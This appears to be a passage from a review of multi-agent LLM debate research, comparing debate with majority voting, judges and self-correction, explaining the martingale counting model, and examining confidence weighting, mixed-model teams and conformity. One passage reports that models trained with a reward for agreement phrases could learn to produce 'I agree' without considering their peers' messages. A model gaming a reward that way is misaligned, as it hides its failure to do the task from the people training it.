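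The judge clearly outperformed the other rules only with Phi-4-mini, the weakest debater, where it scored almost seven points above the next-best rule. In the other rows it was within half a point of the best alternative, which is less than the variation between runs. On yes-or-no questions about contracts, Qwen2.5 and GPT-5-mini each did better alone than in a debate under any of the rules.

Stance entropy mainly saved tokens. With seven Phi-4-mini debaters on MMLU-Pro, it scored 45.0% with 3,150 generated tokens per question, compared with 43.2% and 4,801 for early majority. The confidence rule, which never stops early, used the most tokens and was usually no more accurate.

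A judge can also do worse than a majority vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three different models answer 1,754 questions and then debate them for two rounds. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone debater was right on 175 of them. A GPT-4o judge read the transcripts and overturned the majority 70 times rightly and 94 times wrongly, which lowered accuracy across all the questions by 1.4 points. The judge had some ability to spot a correct minority, since 43% of its reversals were right, compared with 26% if it had reversed every split, but more than half had to be right for the reversals to raise accuracy.

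He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier trained on features of the debates, such as who changed position and who endorsed whom. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. They tuned its threshold separately for each dataset on the same predictions they used to score it, so the net gain of 1.7 points is probably too high. Tillmann, however, cites a 2023 experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which a judge outperformed a majority vote when debates ended without consensus.

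### The judge answering alone

A judge who already knows the answer can pick the right debater without learning anything from the arguments. An improvement over the debaters might then come only from the judge's own knowledge, which a single call to the judge could have provided. The natural control is the judge's accuracy alone, and three of the studies report enough scores to make the comparison. The translation scores below are averages over the three groups of sentences, weighted by group size.

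| Task | Judge | Debaters | One debater alone | Debate with judge | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (1–5) | GPT-3.5 | Two Vicuna 13B | 3.11 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| Translation (1–5) | GPT-3.5 | Two GPT-3.5 | 3.42 | 3.69 | 3.42 |
| MMLU-Pro (%) | Qwen3 32B | Two Llama 3.3 70B | 62.9 | 65.6 | 66.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (%) | Qwen3 32B | Two Qwen3 32B | 66.5 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| MMLU (%) | GPT-5-mini | Five Phi-4-mini | 55.0 | 68.4 | 90.8 |
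| MMLU (%) | GPT-5-mini | Five Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 77.4 | 90.8 |
| MMLU (%) | GPT-5-mini | Five GPT-5-mini | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

The translation rows come from Liang and colleagues, the MMLU-Pro rows from Yao and colleagues, and the MMLU rows from Bilgin and colleagues. Wherever the judge was the stronger model, the debate did better than a single debater but no better than the judge alone. The difference is tiny for Qwen3 and at least 13 points for GPT-5-mini.

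GPT-5-mini was therefore not simply substituting its own answers. It had little opportunity to, because it could choose only among answers the debaters had proposed, it judged only debates that began with disagreement, and its published prompt contains the debaters' messages but not the question. The improvement with Phi-4-mini may well come from recognizing better arguments. Even so, anyone who can call GPT-5-mini would get far better answers to these questions by asking it directly.

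When the judge and debaters are the same model, the judge brings no extra knowledge, so any improvement must come from the exchange, the selection or the additional calls. GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 improved noticeably in this setting, but GPT-5-mini didn't. The two Qwen3 debaters used at least ten calls per question, and Yao and colleagues did not compare them with self-consistency using the same number of calls.

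Part of the judge's advantage there may also come from team size, because two debaters who disagree cannot produce a majority. With two Qwen3 debaters, adding a judge raised accuracy from 66.6% to 71.1%. With three, it raised accuracy only from 72.1% to 72.8%, which is within the margin of error. A better control would be to give the judge the same candidate answers without the arguments. If the judge chose equally well, the debate would have contributed only the candidate answers.

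Judges may also favor text from their own model. In Liang and colleagues' translation debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's side 136 times to 52 when GPT-4 argued the negative and 120 to 77 when it argued the affirmative. They interpret this as bias, but GPT-4 was the better translator on average, so an impartial judge might have chosen it about as often.

When the judge is weaker than the debaters, there is less reason to suspect that it supplied the answer itself. With Vicuna judging two GPT-3.5 debaters, the translations scored 3.47, well above the 3.11 for Vicuna alone but barely above the 3.42 for GPT-3.5 alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines weak judges on tasks where they can check a proposed answer.

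## Five agents with and without the debate rounds

Most debates end in a vote rather than a judge's ruling, and the debaters could also vote before reading one another's answers. To measure what the debate rounds add, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, in the fully connected, sparse and centralized layouts, with T set to 2, 3 and 5, and compared each debate with a majority vote on five first answers. They also gave a mathematical explanation of the result, which several later papers dispute or try to work around.

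### Nine debates against one vote

With Qwen2.5 7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time on average, and the vote was right 76.9% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0% and 72.4%. The table gives the averages for the debates.

| Layout | Qwen, T = 2 | Qwen, T = 3 | Qwen, T = 5 | Llama, T = 2 | Llama, T = 3 | Llama, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
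| Sparse | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Centralized | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

The vote beat all nine debates with both models and used far less compute. It took five calls, while a fully connected debate took 15 with T = 2 and 30 with T = 5. Longer debates did worse in the fully connected and sparse layouts.

The results are split between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. These are Qwen's scores. The debate is the fully connected one at T = 2, which was the best of the nine.

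| Benchmark | Questions | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 300 | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 272 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 126 | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 300 | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
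| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two texts) | 300 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

Debate beat the vote on four benchmarks and tied on a fifth. Its largest lead was eight questions, on CommonsenseQA. The others were small: three questions on medicine, two on formal logic, and three on HH-RLHF, where every score is close to chance. The vote has a higher average only because of the two math tasks, and without them debate would lead by 1.3 points. With Llama, the vote beat the same debate on five benchmarks and lost on formal logic, by one question, and on HH-RLHF.

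In most other tests, debate and the vote gave similar scores. With Qwen2.5 32B, the vote scored 94.3% on grade-school mathematics and the best debate 94.0%, and both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. Three GPT-4 debaters with T = 1 beat the vote by 0.7 points on CommonsenseQA, tied on HellaSwag and scored slightly lower on the other two tasks. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5 7B different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat the vote on medicine by 1.8 points, or five questions. On grade-school mathematics, a similar team scored at least 4.7 points below the vote.

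How the final answer is extracted affects the scores more than most of these differences do. Choi and colleagues told each debater to put its answer in curly brackets in a fixed form. When they instead used the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' code, Qwen's vote on grade-school mathematics fell from 94.0% to 67.0% and its debate from 88.7% to 75.3%, so the debate now scored higher than the vote with the same model. A debate can therefore appear to beat a vote because its later messages are easier for a program to read. This doesn't prove that Du and colleagues' own scores were wrong, since GPT-3.5 may have kept to the requested format better than Qwen did.

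### Debate as counting

To explain why the debate rounds added so little, Choi and colleagues modeled each debater as holding a belief, drawing an answer from it, and updating the belief by counting the other debaters' answers.

The debater's belief is a list of positive numbers, α = (α₁, …, α_K), one for each of K possible answers. These numbers work like counts of past evidence. In each round, the debater draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these parameters, then draws its answer using those probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of giving answer k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of the counts. If answer 1 is correct, p = α₁/S is both the debater's belief in the correct answer and its chance of giving it.

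After each round, the debater adds one count for every answer it reads, including its own. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, its new belief is

p′ = (α₁ + c)/(S + n).

Suppose all the debaters hold the same belief p. Each gives the right answer with probability p, so the expected value of c is np. Since α₁ = pS, the expected new belief is

(pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

The belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it stays the same. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

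In this example, five debaters answer a question with two options. Each starts with the counts (3, 2), which means a 60% belief in the right answer. The table shows what can happen in the first exchange.

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 60% |
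| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 80% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. On average, the team's shifts toward the truth after lucky first answers are canceled out by its shifts away from the truth after unlucky ones.

### What the vote does that the exchange doesn't

The same table gives the accuracy of a majority vote on the first answers. The majority is right when at least three of the five debaters are right, which happens 34.6 + 25.9 + 7.8 = 68.3% of the time. Each debater alone is right 60% of the time, so voting adds 8.3 percentage points without any communication.

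Choi and colleagues prove a general version. Let Δ be the gap between the chance of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If N > K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

With enough voters, the right answer almost always wins if it is more likely than any rival, even if its probability is below half. In the example, K = 2 and Δ = 0.2, so the bound applies only above 50 debaters. A second bound, for debaters who are right more than half the time, covers any team size but guarantees only a 9.5% chance of a correct vote here, well below the true 68.3%. The theorem also requires the right answer to be the most likely one. If each debater were right only 40% of the time, a vote among five would be right 32% of the time.

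Debate can make the vote less accurate even when the average belief stays the same. In the example, the vote would be right 68.3% of the time before the debate, 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after two. The exchange gives all five debaters the same new belief, so unlucky first answers make all of them less reliable at once. A lucky round helps the later vote less than an unlucky one hurts it, because above 50% individual accuracy, each extra point adds less to the vote's accuracy than the one before. The counting model therefore predicts that debate slightly lowers the team's accuracy on questions it would usually get right. The measured declines from T = 2 to T = 5 are larger than the model predicts.

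### How well the model fits

As a check, Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of the individual debaters over five rounds, and most of the lines are nearly flat. One exception is Qwen on formal logic, where accuracy fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5%. They also reran single rounds of sparse debates on formal logic five times each. For both models, the average accuracy after the round was within about two points of the accuracy before it.

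However, the plotted series starts after the first exchange, and the largest changes seem to happen during that exchange. The single-answer scores are a reasonable estimate of the debaters' accuracy at round 0. By that measure, Qwen's average debater dropped from 81.4% to 54.0% on arithmetic and from 87.1% to 77.4% on grade-school mathematics in the first round. Llama lost about ten and eight points on the same tasks. These drops conflict with the martingale theory, but the theory does fit Qwen's other five benchmarks, where the first exchange changed average accuracy by less than two points.

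Persuasion is an unlikely cause of the drop. After two rounds, Qwen's average debater scored 48.8% on arithmetic, but the team's vote scored 76.0%. Debaters who had talked one another into the same mistake would have voted for it, so the wrong answers must have been scattered. Lost or garbled final answers would produce that pattern, and messages cut off at the 512-token limit might too, but Choi and colleagues don't examine the cause. These two tasks account for all of the vote's lead over debate with Qwen, so it is safer to conclude that debate added little for that model than that it did harm in general.

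### Counting answers without weighing arguments

The proof depends on the simplification that each message adds one count, whether its derivation is sound or contains an obvious mistake. This leaves out the main reason for holding a debate. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell when debaters saw answers without reasoning, which suggests that real models use more than the counts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the missing part. After reading the messages, each debater also adds counts based on its own assessment of them, which they call a private critique. If the critique adds m counts in total and an expected b of them go to the right answer, its advantage is δ = b − mp. With equal weight on each peer's answer, the expected belief becomes

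p + δ/(S + m + n).

The belief rises if the critique puts more weight on the right answer than the debater already does. Suppose the counts are again (3, 2) and the critique is worth two counts, with 80% of them on the right answer. The expected belief goes from 60% to (3 + 1.6 + 3)/(5 + 2 + 5) = 63.3%. A second round raises it to 65.1% and a third to 66.2%. The gains shrink because each round's evidence is a smaller share of the total. A critique that put only half its weight on the right answer would lower the belief to 58.3% in the first round. Setting δ = 0 recovers Choi and colleagues' result.

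Only experiments can show whether δ is positive. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested three small Qwen models that had been trained to solve mathematics problems on their own, comparing a vote by five copies with a debate at T = 1. Averaged over four problem sets, debating changed accuracy by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.6 points, which is about what the counting model predicts. They then trained the models on pairs of conflicting solutions, rewarding a correct final answer, and the gains from debating rose to 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points. These models thus appear able to learn to weigh arguments, but they did little of it without special training.

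Those debates used ten calls and the votes used only five. On the three sets of contest problems, a vote over 32 answers from the best trained model scored 93.6%, 43.4% and 34.4%, compared with 88.0%, 37.9% and 32.2% for its debate. The comparison lacks a vote over ten answers, which would show which method does better with the same number of calls.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Choi and colleagues, proving that debate amplifies correctness compared with an ensemble whose members don't interact. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats the two results as complementary because they start from different assumptions. In Hu and colleagues' account, a response that strongly fits the truth raises the expected correctness of the next round above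 what it would be without that response. This also holds in the counting model, where any right answer adds a count. The two results differ on whether right messages influence agents more than wrong ones, which a proof can assume either way but can't establish for a given model.

The proof also requires a fixed list of answers to count. Choi and colleagues suggest that debaters could count groups of similar texts in open-ended tasks, and they found roughly flat scores when Qwen debated summaries of 30 news articles. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) objects that the proof doesn't apply to creative writing, which has no finite set of options and varies continuously in quality. The objection removes a reason to expect no improvement, but it doesn't show that debate helps creative writing.

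### Debaters who start alike and read the same messages

Choi and colleagues prove their result for identical debaters who all read one another. In a sparse layout, debaters read different answers and their beliefs diverge, so the proof's condition can fail after one round. Choi and colleagues also show that the pooled belief of a team with different beliefs is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all start with the same total count. A mixed team has no automatic advantage in this model, since its members still count answers without judging them.

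The voting theorem also assumes that the debaters' errors are independent. Copies of one model often share a misconception, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, argue that debate becomes essential in such cases. They selected questions, drawn from six benchmarks, that a single agent consistently got wrong. A vote by five debaters scored 14.0% on these questions, and fully connected debate scored 22.1%.

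The counting model could explain part of this result. On questions that debaters usually get wrong, a vote amplifies the error, and anything that disturbs the majority tends to help. If the counts in the example are reversed to (2, 3), a vote on the first answers is right 31.7% of the time and a vote after one round 33.3%, even though the debaters in the model don't weigh arguments. The measured gain of eight points is larger, so something else may also contribute. But the same disturbance does harm on questions the debaters usually get right, and a user doesn't know in advance which questions those are.

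*Breaking the Martingale Curse* also proposes a remedy, which gives more influence to debaters that accurately predict the others' beliefs. The theory is that a debater that has the right answer can also predict the common wrong one. With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds, the method averaged 43.3% over the six sets of hard questions, compared with 28.6% for ordinary debate. (The main results table gives the average as 49.9%, but its six scores average 43.3%.) It is still unclear how the method affects accuracy on questions where the majority is right.

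Finally, the exchange itself makes the voters less independent. Liu, Chen and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters,

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how strongly the debaters' answers are correlated. With ρ = 0, five debaters count as five. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 1.7. In a fully connected debate everyone reads the same messages, so ρ rises with each round, and conformity raises it further. This gives a plausible account of why many debates improve briefly and then decline: any benefit from critique shrinks with each round while the vote at the end loses strength.

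### Protecting answers that are already right

If the average belief stays level because corrections and harmful flips balance, a designer can try to prevent the harmful flips. Choi and colleagues tried two rules that treat the majority answer as likely to be correct. Under the "Conformist" rule, a debater whose answer matched the previous round's majority keeps it. Under the "Follower" rule, a debater adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new response as usual.

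With Qwen in the fully connected layout at T = 2, both rules raised average accuracy from plain debate's 73.3% to 76.3%. (The main results give plain debate 73.8% because they list formal logic at 55.6% instead of the 52.4% used here. The lower figure also turns debate's two-question lead on that benchmark into a two-question deficit.) At T = 5, one rule raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and the other to 75.8%. More than two of the three points gained at T = 2 came from arithmetic, where plain debate had done badly. Neither rule reached the 76.9% achieved by voting on the first answers. Both rules make a debate behave more like that vote, but they use at least three times as many calls.

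An "oracle" version, which requires knowing the correct answer, shows how much room for improvement there is. Any debater who gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. At T = 5, this version scored 82.9% on average and raised the formal logic score from 50.0% to 68.3%. This is a generous upper limit because a debater who guesses gets a new chance every round, and the rule keeps lucky guesses as well as sound corrections.

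### Confidence and more varied first answers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change which answers enter the debate and how much each answer counts. Neither change needs access to the right answer.

To vary the first answers, they sample ten responses and keep the five with the most distinct answers. The share of questions where at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. The debate that follows is still a martingale. The accompanying proof assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed, which isn't always true. If seven of ten samples are right and the other three make three different mistakes, a vote over all ten easily picks the right answer, but the selected five contain only two right answers. Across 26,624 debates, the number of distinct first answers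 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the gain from debate for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

Each debater reports its confidence as a score from 0 to 10 along with its answer. In the mathematical version, the score becomes a weight between 0 and 1, and each answer adds its weight to the counts instead of a full count. If right answers carry more confidence than wrong ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises. With counts of (3, 2) again, and weights of 0.8 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, it rises from 60% to about 64% after one round. If the weights are swapped, it falls to about 56%.

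Zhu and colleagues present a proof that belief rises on average whenever confidence is positively correlated with correctness. One step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the conclusion can fail if the correlation is slight and confidence varies widely among right answers. It still holds in cases like the one above.

Models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained the debaters to report calibrated confidence scores and to use their peers' scores. During this training, the models began to ignore their peers' messages and output only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues had to add a reward for phrases such as "I agree" to keep the models engaging with each other. However, a model can learn to produce such phrases without considering what its peers wrote.

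The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, calculated from their reported scores. The debates have five debaters and T = 4.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

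Plain debate again lost to the vote, which repeats Choi and colleagues' main result. With varied first answers alone, debate led the vote by about a point or less, but on the full MMLU it trailed by more than two points with both models. Debate with confidence led by 1.3 and 2.5 points. Some of that lead could come from the extra training, so Zhu and colleagues also trained debaters without the confidence reward. With varied first answers, those debaters averaged 74.0% and 70.0%, so about two points can be attributed to confidence with Qwen and one with Llama. The trained debaters also beat the vote on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not used in training.

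These results are the clearest signs in this line of work that debate can beat a vote on ordinary questions, but the methods used very different numbers of calls. A debate with five debaters and T = 4 takes 25 calls, or 30 if ten first answers are sampled, while a vote over five answers takes five. Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote over the ten answers they had already sampled, or one over the trained debaters' answers before they read one another's messages.

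## Teams of one model and teams of several

Debaters get further attempts at the question as well as their peers' messages. *The Cost of Consensus*, a May 2026 experiment by Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna, separates the effect of the extra attempts from that of the messages for teams of ten copies of one model. Other experiments test whether teams of different models gain more from exchanging messages.

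### Ten copies with and without their peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ten debaters each answered alone and then revised twice (T = 2), for 30 calls per question. Before each revision, a debater read the answers, stated confidence and shortened explanations of the other nine. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard, which consists of grade-school word problems with the numbers replaced by large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which draws on five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

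Two controls also used ten debaters, 30 calls and a final vote. In the self-correction control, each debater received the revision prompt and its own previous answer but no peer messages, so comparing it with debate measures the effect of those messages. In the "noise" control, debaters read explanations that their peers had written for unrelated problems. The prompt stayed long but lost its relevant content, so comparing this control with debate shows whether that content helped.

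| Benchmark | Model | One answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction | Debate tokens ÷ self-correction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 2.2 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 2.2 |
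| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 2.7 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six tests, though Llama's deficits could be chance. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the paper's text gives the range as 2.1 to 3.4). On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's score compared with a single answer. Irrelevant explanations also more than doubled it, so good advice from peers can't be the main reason for the gain. One likely factor is that the first prompt limits the explanation to four lines, while the revision prompt doesn't.

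The deficit depends on the settings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard became a 1.7-point lead, which is well within chance. Showing each debater two peers instead of nine hardly changed Qwen's accuracy and cut token use by more than half. In a small test with a reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, against 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote on the first answers. On GSM-Hard, debate scored slightly below both.

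### What the conformity figures count

*The Cost of Consensus* attributes much of the damage to conformity, with rates of up to 85.5% for the three small models and 95.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. The paper defines the rate as the chance that a debater abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer. However, captions in the appendix define it as the share of all debaters whose answer matches the most common peer answer, including those who never changed their answers. The noise control on MMLU-Hard fits the second definition. Debaters were shown answer letters from other questions, and the rate was still about 25%, as expected by chance with four options. The high figures therefore seem to measure mostly agreement.

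In the last round of Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard, 6.9% of right answers became wrong and 18.8% of wrong answers became right. Under self-correction, 6.2% of right answers became wrong, so debating with peers added little to that risk. In the last round of Ministral's debates, by contrast, 70.0% of right answers became wrong. There were 100 cases in which Ministral teams solved a GSM-Hard problem by self-correction but not by debate. In 56 of them, most of the debating team had been right before the exchange.

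The paper also reports an "oracle gap", the share of questions where at least one debater ends with the right answer but the vote is wrong. The gap reached 32.3 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard and ranged from 13.7 to 24.3 points on MMLU-Hard. But on MMLU-Hard, all three models had larger gaps under self-correction, from 21.0 to 41.7 points, so debate can't be the main cause there. Part of the gap is also luck, because if ten debaters guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

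On MMLU-Hard, debate hurt results before the vote because it left more questions with no correct answer to vote for than self-correction did. With Qwen, at least one final answer was right on 87.7% of questions under self-correction but on only 74.3% after debate.

### Three debaters against nine samples

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine debate calls with nine independent samples on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each team had three copies of one model. The table gives average accuracy on 100 questions per task.

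| Task | One answer | Debate, nine calls | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on the three tasks with room for improvement. It had no advantage over nine samples on any of them, and on CommonsenseQA it scored 2.3 points lower.

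Two technical faults could have changed this conclusion. In the original runs, some long debates filled the context window and produced empty final answers, which counted as wrong. Fixing this shrank debate's average deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a limit on thinking tokens favored debate. It cut off many independent samples before they reached an answer, while later rounds of debate could finish sooner by building on peers' answers. When Ferreira and colleagues raised the limit, debate went from leading by 3.2 points to trailing by 0.6.

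The study also varied the number of rounds for ten teams, each with three different models. Voting on the first answers gave 84.6% accuracy, and one exchange raised this to 87.2%. With more rounds, up to T = 4, accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. Teams of only weak models gained most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%. But that exchange also doubles the calls from three to six, and the experiment didn't compare it with a vote over six samples, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

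Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities in their first answers, while same-model teams overturned 42.9%. This fits the idea that a different model can more easily correct a mistake shared by copies of one model. It doesn't establish that mixed teams argue better, because their wrong majorities may have been easier to overturn, since two models outvoting a third is a weaker majority than three copies making the same mistake. The figures also leave out the right majorities that debate overturned. Across all debaters and questions, corrective flips were more common than harmful ones (7.6% compared with 4.0%), yet nine samples did as well as debate.

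### The argument for mixing models

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, made an influential case for mixed teams. They first tested five debate methods, including those of Du and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues, on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six calls per question. None significantly beat a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations.

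The prompts partly explain this poor showing. The single model was told to think step by step, while the debaters in Du and colleagues' method were not. When Zhang and colleagues added the instruction, that method's MMLU score with GPT-4o-mini rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. Over the seven benchmarks where self-consistency is possible, debate then averaged 80.5% and self-consistency 80.4%.

The proposed method, Heter-MAD, keeps the debate method but picks a model at random for every message, here GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability. A debater can therefore switch models between rounds, and in a team of three there is a one in four chance that all three debaters will start with the same model.

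The reported improvements of 2.7% to 8.2% are relative to the average of the two same-model teams, but someone choosing a team would compare the mixed team with the better of the two. The table gives average accuracy over the nine benchmarks for the four methods tested with mixed models. In Exchange-of-Thought, debaters with different personas see one another's confidence. AgentVerse assigns roles for each question and has an evaluator check the answer.

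| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixed | Mixed minus better team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | −1.7 |

A single chain of thought from GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly above all four mixed teams. Adding the step-by-step instruction to Du and colleagues' debate method raised the mixed team's average to 79.3%, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4o-mini debating copies of itself. The mixed team also beat GPT-4o-mini's self-consistency on six of seven benchmarks. This is the paper's best evidence for mixing, but Zhang and colleagues did not run a vote over independent answers from both models, so the gain could come from having two models rather than from the debate.

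### What to compare a mixed team with

A team of different models needs two baselines. The first is a vote over independent samples from the same models, with the same number of calls, which isolates the effect of debate. The second gives the whole budget to the best model alone, which tests whether mixing models was worthwhile.

Suppose three models make independent errors, and one is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 79.2% of the time. A debate that raised the team's accuracy to 85% would beat the vote, but it would still be a poor use of the budget because the best model alone is more accurate.

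Wynn and colleagues found real teams like this. They debated with T = 2, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Team | Task | Best member, one answer | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | MMLU | 82.6 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| One of each | Grade-school mathematics | 93.2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| One GPT, two Llama | MMLU | 82.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | Grade-school mathematics | 93.2 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
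| Two Llama, one Mistral | MMLU | 55.6 | 51.8 | 43.6 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | Grade-school mathematics | 76.4 | 82.6 | 75.8 |

In the team with one of each model, debate raised the MMLU score by 5.6 points, but a single call to GPT-4o-mini would have scored 19 points higher. In the last row, the vote beat the best member's single answer, but the debate then lost that gain.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in 80 three-model teams with a vote over nine samples from the same models, three from each. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, and a repeat on new questions found almost the same gap. In teams of three strong models, debate scored slightly higher than the vote, at 93.7% against 93.2%. Their per-model scores show that nine samples from Qwen3.5 27B, the best model available to the teams, averaged 93.5% on the same tasks. This comparison slightly favors the single model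 because the best model was chosen after seeing the scores. A stricter test would choose the best member on separate questions.

Weaker models gained more from pooling their answers. In 19 combinations of team and task, debate among weak or middling models beat the best member's single answer by at least ten points. In those cases debate gained 13.5 points on average and the vote gained 16.4, so the debate was unnecessary even there.

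The clearest counterexample comes from *The Cost of Consensus*. A team of five copies of Llama and five of Ministral scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debating, though on only 100 problems. This beat both baselines, which were the same team under self-correction (50.0%) and the best same-model team, Ministral under self-correction (48.3%). On MMLU-Hard, the mixed team scored 48.0% after debating, below both baselines.

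A team of Qwens and Llamas scored 33.7% with debate on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8% for a team of only Qwens. That result is hard to trust because, before the exchange, at least one of the mixed team's ten members was right on only 19.3% of problems, while one Qwen alone scored 25.6% in the main experiment. A team with five Qwens should have at least one right answer as often as a single Qwen does, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

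### Why debaters give up correct answers

Debaters sometimes change their answers without seeing their peers' responses. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and had each copy answer again under three conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37% of their answers when answering alone. Of the answers that stayed the same when the copies answered alone, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only its peers' answers.

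Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 switched from one wrong answer to another. Debaters averaged 45.9% accuracy on these questions when they saw their peers' reasoning and 42.2% when they answered again alone. Yet the majority vote over the full set of questions was 77.35% accurate in both conditions, because peers' reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong. A debater's correction changes the result only if its vote is decisive. Sharing reasoning also used 57% more tokens.

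The number of peers behind an answer strongly affects a debater's choice. When Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a debater's four peers were right, its accuracy was 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer had little influence against three who were wrong. Wynn and colleagues found that debaters were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else supported it. Telling debaters that they would be scored only on correctness did not reduce switches from right to wrong answers.

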